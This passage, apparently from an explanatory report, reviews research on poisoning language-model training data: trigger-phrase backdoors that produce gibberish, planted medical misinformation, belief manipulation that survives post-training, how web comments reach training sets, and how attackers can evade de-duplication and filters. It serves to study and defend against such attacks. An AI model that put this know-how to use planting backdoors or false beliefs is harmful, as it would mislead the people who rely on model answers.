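A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the mistakes were random and 48.8% when they followed one false rule. The second score is below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign higher probability to shorter strings. On problems where both solutions had the same length, it scored 49.3%.

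So the model favoured right solutions somewhat more than their frequency would predict, but only when the mistakes were random. This may be because right solutions share the same rules, so each one helps the model to predict the next, whereas it has to memorise each random mistake separately. A consistent false rule may be as easy to learn as the true one. Krestnikov began with a version of this idea, based on how far each set of solutions can be compressed, but two experiments failed to confirm it.

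The three smaller models scored below 50% even with random mistakes, partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that had never appeared in training. On a second collection, where each problem was paired with either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred right solutions, and the score reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Earlier research on contradictory training data usually used a pairwise test, which compares the right solution with a single wrong one. That test makes the same 86-million-parameter model look much better. The right solution gets 77.6% of the probability when it is compared only with the mistake that appeared in the training text. A common variant of the test compares average probability per token, and the right solution scores higher than that mistake on 87.4% of problems.

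The pairwise test overstates the preference because it compares the right solution with only one mistake at a time, which is also why 1842 led by 60 to 2. Suppose a model gives 50% to the right solution and 5% to each of ten possible mistakes. The right solution beats each mistake by ten to one, even though right and wrong solutions have the same total probability. Measured from the 50% line, the pairwise figures exaggerate the preference three- to fourfold. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at 48%. An earlier version of the paper used this increase as its central evidence, but Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim.

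A chatbot's users can still benefit when the wrong answers differ from one another. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most likely solutions to 500 problems, the models trained with random mistakes got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Some of that gap may come from a real tendency to favor correct solutions, and some from probability being split among different wrong solutions, as it is among the scattered dates.

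Krestnikov also varied how common the mistakes were. With four random mistakes for every right solution, frequency alone would give the right one 20%, but at 86 million parameters it held 36%, or 31% on problems with solutions of equal length. With a consistent false rule, frequency dominated. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of them. (The pairwise test is fair here, because one rule produces only one wrong answer.)

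### Larger models and patterned mistakes

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models of a newer design, up to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they had not seen. These runs added a third kind of mistake, in which the wrong answer was the right product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One visible digit of the problem determined the offset, so the mistakes differed from problem to problem but a model could learn to predict them. The table gives the right solution's share of the probability, with 50% again meaning no preference.

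| Parameters | Random mistakes | One false rule | Mistakes that depend on a visible digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

The contrast between random mistakes and one false rule persists at every model size, and the preference for right solutions does not grow with size. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored only 51.2% with random mistakes, so the effect may depend partly on the model's design.

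The last column suggests that false statements need not be identical to escape correction, as long as they follow a pattern the model can learn. It does not show that the models came to favour the false answers, because the right answer still held between 64% and 72% of the probability when compared with only the false answer that the digit picked out. Krestnikov points out that a share below 50% could also mean that the model was less sure of its arithmetic.

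Mathematics has unusually strict rules, so Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One altered version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other made the same replacement everywhere, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Half of each training mix was unaltered text. With consistent replacements, models of up to 86 million parameters favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, which is no sign of a preference for the truth. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this is weak evidence of such a preference. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so there were an enormous number of possible false versions, and a model that merely matched frequencies would have favoured the true paragraph in nearly every pair.

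The models did favour correct solutions over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. They gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps the rule clashed with correct arithmetic elsewhere in the text. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov added steps that tied the results of different problems together. The models then favoured correct solutions over a consistent false rule in 60% to 71% of pairs, but this experiment used only the pairwise test.

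If such conflicts do weaken a false claim, some facts are better protected than others. A false boiling point for water would conflict with much of the writing about chemistry and cooking, but a false founding date for Tarnwick might conflict with little besides a page about the town's centenary.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the experiment separates the effect of false statements agreeing with one another from the effect of how often they appear, which is rarely possible with real web text. The models showed a modest preference for truth, which disappeared in nearly every test when the mistakes followed a single rule.

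### Planted and coordinated are different things

False pages, whether planted or accidental, can repeat the same claim or make different ones. In many cases, though, accidental errors are harmless noise and planted ones are coordinated and dangerous.

| | The false pages agree | The false pages scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Dozens of sites copy one typing mistake | Dozens of writers each misremember the year differently |
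| Planted | The tourist office posts 1824 on dozens of sites | The tourist office has a program write the pages but forgets to fix the year |

Common misconceptions are the clearest case of accidental agreement. Many people write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck without anyone organising them. Copying also produces agreement, since one careless sentence in a popular source can be repeated in a hundred other places. Even two typists who have never met could easily make the same mistake, such as swapping two digits of 1842 to give 1824. Angluin and Laird's guarantee would not cover such cases, even though nobody meant any harm, because the errors are not independent.

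The theory of malicious errors also applies to errors that nobody intended. Kearns and Li place no restrictions on the bad examples, and they say their model can describe a burst of errors from faulty transmission equipment. Krestnikov likewise compares the consistent false rule both to common human misconceptions and to data poisoning.

Planted pages that disagree with one another, on the other hand, are mostly wasted effort. If the tourist office's program spread its pages evenly across 50 wrong years, the office would need more than 3,000 pages to match the effect of 61 pages that all gave the same year. Disagreeing pages could still help someone who only wanted to make chatbots less likely to give the right date. Two hoaxers who promote different years may also make each other's pages less effective.

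For the learner, then, agreement matters and intent does not.

### What intent adds

Intent still affects which false pages exist. Suppose 1,000 towns each have 60 pages with the correct date and one page with an accidental error. By the counting argument, the model's answer does not change for any town. Somebody who instead plants 1,000 false pages, 100 for each of ten towns, can change all ten answers if each town's pages give the same false date. Accidental errors also concentrate on some subjects, as popular myths do, but only someone planting pages deliberately can choose a subject because changing the answer would be useful.

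An attacker can also build on other people's mistakes. If 25 pages already give the year as 1824 by mistake, planting another 36 is enough to outnumber 60 correct pages. An attacker who would accept any wrong year would therefore do best to choose the wrong year that is already most common.

Rarely mentioned subjects are the easiest targets, because few true pages compete with the false ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples harms a classifier more than adding wrong ones. In their digit experiments, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. There are usually few accidental errors about obscure subjects, because few people write about them. An attacker can publish many false pages about such a subject, or even invent the subject, as the scientists behind the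 fake eye disease bixonimania did.

Attackers can also adapt to defences. The history site's owner will not react if a developer changes a filter, but the tourist office might. If de-duplication removes identical pages, the office can reword them. If a filter looks for sites that appeared in the same week, the office can launch its sites over a year. The malicious-error model allows for this by giving the adversary full knowledge of the learner.

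*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an attacker who can inspect the entire data set before altering it with one who can replace only examples selected by chance. It proves that the first attacker's extra power makes almost no difference for learners that must cope with any source of data. For a learner built for one known source, it can matter enormously. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the share of bad examples that an efficient learner can withstand may be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor against the first attacker.

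The tourist office can vary its pages, but it has to keep the year the same, because scattered years would defeat the purpose. Agreement alone doesn't reveal the planted pages, because the true pages also agree with one another. A filter that dropped claims merely because many pages repeat them would drop 1842 too. Contradictions don't help much more. In the theory that Blanc and colleagues study, the correct rule gives each example only one label, so two opposite labels for the same example prove that the adversary supplied at least one of them. Honest web pages contradict one another all the time, so a conflict between 1842 and 1824 proves only that some of the pages are wrong.

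## How much false text does it take to change a model's answers?

A model trained on 61 web pages that give a wrong date and 60 that give the right one will not necessarily repeat the wrong date. Researchers therefore measure the effect of false text directly, by training models on text that contains a known amount of planted material and comparing them with models trained without it.

In one widely quoted result, a model became more likely to write harmful medical statements after misinformation replaced 0.001% of its training text. In another, 250 documents were enough to teach models of four sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents contained no false claim, and the trigger phrase appears on no genuine web page, whereas training text that includes a false claim usually also includes accurate pages that contradict it. The two results together therefore don't show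 that 250 false web pages could change what any chatbot says about anything.

### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with The Pile, a public collection of training text. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these topics appear over 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team had a language model write false articles about some of the topics and kept the others for comparison.

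The team's first experiments used a high proportion of false text. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from false articles about one medical field. True documents that mention any of the 60 topics make up only about 4.5% of The Pile, so the models may have seen nearly as much false text as true text on the targeted topics. The models wrote more harmful statements about those topics, and also about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

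The team then tried smaller amounts of false text, using misinformation about vaccines. The smallest amount with a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters. That is one million tokens out of about 100 billion, or 2,000 articles. To measure harm, people read hundreds of passages in which the models continued short openings about a vaccine's safety, risks or side effects.

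Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the team's finding of a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at this dose. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. The increase is probably 4.8 percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8%, say from 6.9% to 7.2%, would be far too small to detect in a few hundred passages. So the dose had a real effect, but the great majority of the model's answers did not contain the misinformation. Clean models also make medical mistakes, so the planted articles do not account for the whole 7%.

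The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five medical tests. One of these, MedQA, has 1,273 questions in the style of doctors' licensing exams. A test like that could miss a change confined to a few topics. Models this small also probably score close to chance on such exams, which leaves little room for a drop, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the same tests would expose a poisoned model that was good at medicine.

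The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts to repair the poisoned models: telling them to follow the best medical evidence, giving them relevant research abstracts, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the first two had little chance of working because the models had not learned to follow instructions.

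Checking the output worked better. A language model breaks each passage into simple statements, such as "drug X may treat disease Y". A program then looks up each statement in a database of 416,302 medical relations from published research and flags those it cannot find. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages.

The check also raises many false alarms. About 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful, but harmful passages were very common in the test. If the reported figures all describe the same passages, about 71% of those passages were harmful, and the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms for a model that gave harmful answers 7% of the time.

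### Four attacks and what survived post-training

Alber and colleagues mostly tested base models, but people use models that have been through post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The main poisoning rate, the share of training tokens that the attacker supplies, was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. The researchers then post-trained the models on example answers to imitate, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The post-training data contained no planted text.

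| Attack | Trigger phrase needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger were gibberish |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour one side of a comparison | No | Models of every size leaned towards the planted side |

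Even before safety training, the models could not reliably write a coherent answer to a harmful request, so the third attack's failure was not due to that training.

The fourth attack, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation, is the one that resembles a false web page. It covered 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. The planted claim in every factual comparison was false, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 40 questions and answers in the training text and ten more questions held back for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite.

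After post-training, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did, by up to about 25 percentage points. The effect also appeared in the models' written answers. When asked to compare the areas of Texas and California, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered that Texas is slightly smaller.

Changing the models' answers took a great deal of text. The paper's count of its training runs implies that all 100 comparisons shared one token budget, which gives each about a million tokens. To fill that, a handful of short exchanges must have appeared in training hundreds of times. Unlike most web pages, all the planted text was also written as chats between a user and an assistant, the same format the researchers used to test the models.

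Zhang and colleagues are often cited for a much lower rate, 0.001%, but they tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack. It survived post-training at 0.001% and had no clear effect at 0.0001%. These runs don't show how little text the false comparisons would have needed.

### The 250 documents

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, every model trained on the same amount of text. Developers normally give larger models more text, which might dilute the planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text and repeated each run with three random seeds. Each planted document contained ordinary prose, then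 a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. If perplexity rises by 50 when the trigger appears in the prompt, the output is visibly degraded. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents worked on both models, even though their share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller for the largest. Results were similar when the smaller models were trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

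The two gibberish experiments agree quite well. In one, 100 documents (about 170,000 tokens) were too few, and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough. In the other, Zhang and colleagues found a threshold between two rates that come to 100,000 and one million tokens.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of planted examples again predicted success better than their share of the training data did. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text, at a rate that varied with how the planted examples had been arranged. Number was also the better predictor when they poisoned post-training data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training.

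More complicated behaviour may need more text. In a single run reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after full post-training at poisoning rates of 0.01% or lower.

### Share and absolute count

Why did 20 times as much clean text make no difference? If a model matches the frequencies in its text, and f pages give the false answer to a question while t pages give the true one, the false answer's probability is

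f / (f + t)

This formula depends only on the text that answers the same question, not on the size of the whole collection. For a trigger phrase, t is zero, because nobody else uses the phrase. Gibberish follows it every time, whether the rest of the collection holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The planted documents only need to be numerous enough for the model to learn the pattern before it fades.

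The number of planted documents needed did not rise with model size, which is slightly surprising. The training data for the 13-billion-parameter model contained roughly one planted document per billion tokens, and a model partly forgets what it learned from one before the next appears. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the longer gaps.

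A false claim about a real subject is different because t is not zero. Suppose a developer doubles a collection by adding more web pages of the same kind, which also doubles the number of correct pages on each subject.

| What the planted text is about | Correct pages | Planted pages needed | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase | 0 | Enough to be learned | About the same |
| An invented disease | 0 at first | Enough to be learned | About the same, until honest pages mention it |
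| The founding of Tarnwick | 60 | 61 | 121 |
| The capital of a large country | 10,000 | 10,001 | 20,001 |

In the last two rows the attacker needs a constant share of the collection, so the required number of pages grows with it. If the developer instead doubled the collection by adding computer code, there would still be 60 correct pages about Tarnwick, and the attacker would still need 61. The attacker has to outnumber the honest text on the same question, and whether that takes a constant share or a constant number of pages depends on whether that text grows with the collection.

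Alber and colleagues, quoted by TechSpot, estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the share of false text must stay at 0.001%. If the number of articles mattered instead, 2,000 would still be enough. The higher figure seems more plausible because there is a lot of honest writing about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of it. To settle the question, someone would have to keep the false articles fixed and vary the amount of honest text about vaccines.

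### False facts in models that know the true ones

Two other groups gave models false facts through continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes pretraining on new text after the original run has finished, usually to bring the model up to date.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts. They prepared a plausible false version of each fact, such as that Marseille is the capital of France or that the tiger is the fastest animal, and wrote both the true and false versions in the styles of news, forums, encyclopedias, academic papers and social media. The new training text contained only statements about these facts, and the researchers varied the share that was false.

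| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

At every share, another 25–35% of the answers typically matched neither version, and the rest were correct. According to the paper's abstract, false shares of 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of responses, but at 50% the figure was only about 30%.

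These percentages are shares of the text about the questions themselves, which corresponds to f / (f + t), so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.001% in the medical experiment, which was a share of all training text. The results are roughly what frequency matching predicts. When 10% of the text about the questions was false, slightly less than 10% of the answers were false. At 50%, the models still gave somewhat more correct answers than false ones, perhaps because they had learned the correct answers in their original pretraining.

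Answers mostly stayed the same over long stretches of training and then flipped abruptly from true to false. Answers about well-known, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised facts. One would expect the opposite on the web, where thousands of other pages repeat well-known facts correctly, but in this experiment the new text gave every fact the same mix of true and false statements.

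In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, from 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on text that named the wrong capitals for countries, with sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 false statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital to the true one on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. At 500 statements per fact, two of the smaller models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

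Between 500 and 1,000 false statements were enough to change the model's answers about some of the best-known facts. But the model saw them last, after all the ordinary text about France, and without any true statements about the same capitals mixed in. The same 1,000 sentences would probably have much less effect if they were scattered through a full pretraining run. The result is a better guide to what could happen when a developer updates an existing model on a small, badly chosen collection of text.

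Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation written by people for other people. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police said 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on new text that included 100 passages with the false claim (1.76% of the text), then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

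In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to the 10 prompts, out of 12, that did not mention arson. The count varied widely across the three training runs, with 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each. Still, this shows that text with no trigger and no intended effect on language models can change what a model's answers include unprompted, at least when the text is concentrated in a late stage of training. It does not show whether such changes affect the model's decisions.

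### Whether a web comment reaches the training text

All of these experiments put the false text directly into the training data, but someone who posts text on the web can't control whether it gets in. Earlier research looked at expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits as ways to get it in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a public comment on an ordinary web page is to end up in training data.

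They posted nothing on real sites. They took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with test comments, and ran the pages through text extraction and filters like those used for Olmo 3. The estimate multiplies three proportions:

1. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments.
3. Of the pages on which a comment was still present, 5.5% passed the filters.

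0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters removed most of the pages, but they apply to whole pages and mostly reject them for reasons unrelated to the comment. Of the pages with test comments, 28.8% passed the simple rules on length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% passed all three stages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference as significant. They also revised the test comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate.

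If 0.13% of the pages tried yield a comment in the training text, getting 250 comments in would mean trying about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages and consider that feasible with automation. The 190,000 figure can be misleading in either direction. Most of those pages have no comments, and only about 6,300 comments would have to appear on pages with comment sections.

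However, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators deleting comments, and it assumes that the crawler returns after the comment has appeared. It includes a filter for duplicate documents but not the step in which Olmo 3's developers cut passages that recur across the collection. That step would probably remove many copies of the same comment.

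A bigger problem with connecting the estimate to the 250-document result is that the test comments were much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much text. If the effect depends on the amount of text rather than the number of documents, matching it would need around 8,400 comments, which would require about six million pages at the same rate of inclusion. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would be enough.

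Graf and colleagues also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the crawl. The comparison shows how much of the web is exposed to this kind of planting, but it is little help in estimating how much text one person could plant.

Graf and colleagues found no text from advertisers in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in the archive, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code.

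### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text, using several hundred pages that had already passed the filters. The rewriting model paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |
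| A trigger phrase attached to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated word for word | 1.0% |

At that rate, rewriting would leave about three of 250 gibberish documents intact and about 163 of 250 plain claims. Rewriting removes most of the gibberish because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, and gibberish has none. The attack that needs the fewest documents is therefore also the one that rewriting removes most thoroughly. Plain claims survive rewriting and pass quality filters because they are ordinary English sentences.

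### Brand preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues then trained models on such claims. For each of three pairs of brands, such as Citroen and Renault, they wrote short exchanges that always favoured the same brand. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean base models scored between 52% and 55%, close to the neutral 50%.

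At a rate of 0.1%, the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter base model rose 19.0 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. The next table shows the increase for three of the five model sizes and the approximate number of planted tokens, calculated from the size of each training run.

| Parameters | At 0.001% | At 0.01% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000 tokens) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
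| 709 million | +11.1 (280,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

In these results, which involve something closer to an ordinary claim, the absolute count of planted tokens predicts the effect much better than their share of the training data. If share were decisive, the three figures in the 0.001% column should be about the same, but the effect is nearly four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. About 270,000 planted tokens raised the score by 9.5 points in the smallest model and 11.1 points in one 11 times its size. About 2.7 million tokens raised it by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Planting more text than that hardly raised the score further.

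So the near-constant number is not limited to gibberish, but it may not hold for every false claim. Few web pages say which of two car makers is better on rough roads, and the question has no settled answer, so the training data probably contained little that contradicted the planted exchanges. The same would be true of a false claim about an obscure fact, but much less so of one about the height of Mount Everest.

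Post-training on example answers about safety and general conversation, with nothing about the brands, reduced the effect. At 1.3 billion parameters, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the largest size, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference after post-training, with increases of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three rates. Each score is based on 60 test questions, so effects this small may be chance.

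The form of the planted text also mattered. The exchanges in these results were labelled "User" and "Assistant", like the text Zhang and colleagues used. Most writing on the web has no such labels. Without them, at 1.3 billion parameters and a 0.1% rate, the effect was 18.2 points in the base model and −0.3 points after post-training.

That is hard to reconcile with the lasting effect that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens on one pair of brands, while Zhang and colleagues used about one million per comparison, so a shortage of planted text cannot explain the difference. The likeliest reason seems to be that the post-training data differed. Newer post-training examples may teach a model to give balanced answers when someone asks which brand is better. If so, the effect would fade for opinions about brands but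 not necessarily for dates or medical claims. Graf and colleagues did not test false facts, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

### Which results apply to an ordinary false claim

The experiments differ most in what the planted text had to compete with.

| Experiment | Parameters | Smallest dose with a clear effect | Competing honest text | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
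| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 4 billion | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | A lot | Not tested as a full stage |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 604 million to 7 billion | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | None | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues, false comparisons | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1%, the only rate tested | Some | Persisted |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | None | Not tested |
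| Churina and colleagues, known facts | 0.5 billion to 7 billion | Half of the new text | An equal amount | Not tested |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5 billion to 48 billion | 500 to 1,000 statements per fact | Only in earlier training | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, brands | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Between 26,000 and 280,000 tokens | Probably little | Mostly faded |

The vaccine experiment is the best evidence about a false claim on a much-discussed subject, because it mixed the false articles with the honest text in a full pretraining run. It found a modest effect in a small base model. The false comparisons are the best evidence that a wrong fact can outlast post-training, though few people could achieve that dose on the open web. The largest collection used in any of these experiments to train a model from scratch held 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix is more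 than 20 times as large. None of the experiments shows how the honest text in a collection that size would change the dose needed.

For a rarely mentioned subject such as Tarnwick, outnumbering the correct pages is probably easier than getting the model to learn the false claim. A hundred documents were too few to plant gibberish, even though nothing contradicted it, so a model might learn neither the true founding date nor the false one and guess. For a capital city, the correct pages are the main obstacle. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false fact they implanted, but they were not looking for the minimum, and nobody has measured how that minimum rises with the number of correct pages.

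## Which falsehoods have been found in training data, and who put them there?

Most developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so researchers have to infer what false text it contains, whereas in an experiment they choose that text and its amount themselves. Investigators have still traced a nonsense term from microbiology, a Russian article about biological laboratories and a large amount of state media into training collections or into the models themselves. The nonsense term spread by accident, and governments and their broadcasters wrote the rest for human readers. The best-known suspected case of text written for machines is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, but the evidence about its purpose is circumstantial.

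### How to trace a text into a model

Investigators have several methods, which support quite different conclusions.

| Method | What the investigator does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search | Looks up a site's addresses in Common Crawl | Developers could have trained on the page |
| Data-set search | Looks for the page or its wording in a public training collection | Models trained on the whole collection saw the text |
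| Completion test | Gives a model the start of a text and checks whether it produces the rest | The model very probably trained on the text or a copy |
| Training experiment | Trains a model on the text and compares its answers before and after | Such text can change a model's answers |
| Audit of answers | Puts the same questions to finished models in different languages | The answers differ, for whatever reason |

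Web archives are easy to search, but finding a falsehood in one is the weakest evidence that a model was trained on it. Only about one in eighty Common Crawl documents made it through Olmo 3's whole pipeline, and other developers use different filters.

Completion tests work even when the developer publishes nothing about the data. If a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly half the time, which would be remarkably good, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be about one in a million trillion trillion. A long word-for-word continuation is therefore close to proof that the model trained on the article or a copy of it. A failed test proves much less, because models don't retain the exact wording of most of their training text.

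Even a successful test does not show how the model would answer a user's question. A model's output depends on the kind of text it is continuing, as with the forum threads about Tarnwick, so it can reproduce a false article when given the opening sentence and still answer a direct question correctly.

### A microscope technique that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real laboratory technique, though it sounds like one. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the term to two unrelated accidents.

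One falsehood came from a scanning error. The journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in double columns in the 1950s, and the software that later converted the pages to text read straight across both columns. Retraction Watch, a news site about retracted research, describes a 1959 article in which "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so reading across produces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

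The other source of the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" was probably a translation error. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the term in their English captions and abstracts. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

Nobody seems to have objected until November 2022, when a pseudonymous Russian chemist commented on the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it, one of which Springer Nature had retracted. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that an editor was content with the phrase in a paper about cellulose from bacteria, as a short way of writing "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

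Snoswell and colleagues then had several language models continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the term was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The researchers compared what is known about these models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely route. This reasoning is sensible, since GPT-3 learned largely from Common Crawl pages while GPT-2 and BERT did not. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so the difference in data may not be the whole explanation. The tests also don't establish where GPT-3 learned the phrase, which could have been from the bad scans, the Iranian papers or both.

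It is also unclear how much language models have helped to spread the term. It became more common in the 2020s. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested to Retraction Watch that an AI model had picked it up from the scan and that fraudsters had then copied the model's text. But most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, and the missing dot can explain those without any language model. It is also the better explanation for the papers of 2017 and 2019, which appeared before GPT-3.

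This is a very clear case of accidental error, because even a fraudster has no reason to promote a microscope technique that doesn't exist. Some of the people who published the phrase may still have been dishonest. Investigators treat it as a sign of a paper mill, a business that produces fake research papers for sale, and the retracted paper matched a Telegram advertisement that offered authorship for money.

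The two accidents happened to produce the same wrong phrase, so the errors were consistent without any coordination. Almost nothing contradicted them, because people seldom write pages to deny the existence of a technique that nobody has heard of, and the first objections came after OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

Snoswell and colleagues think it highly likely that models have learned other errors of this kind. They are hard to find because an investigator has to know what to search for. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is easy to search for because hardly anyone would write it by chance. A wrong founding date for a town has no distinctive wording, and a model that gives the wrong year may have guessed it. The cases investigators have traced are therefore probably a poor sample of the falsehoods models have learned.

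### State media in the training text

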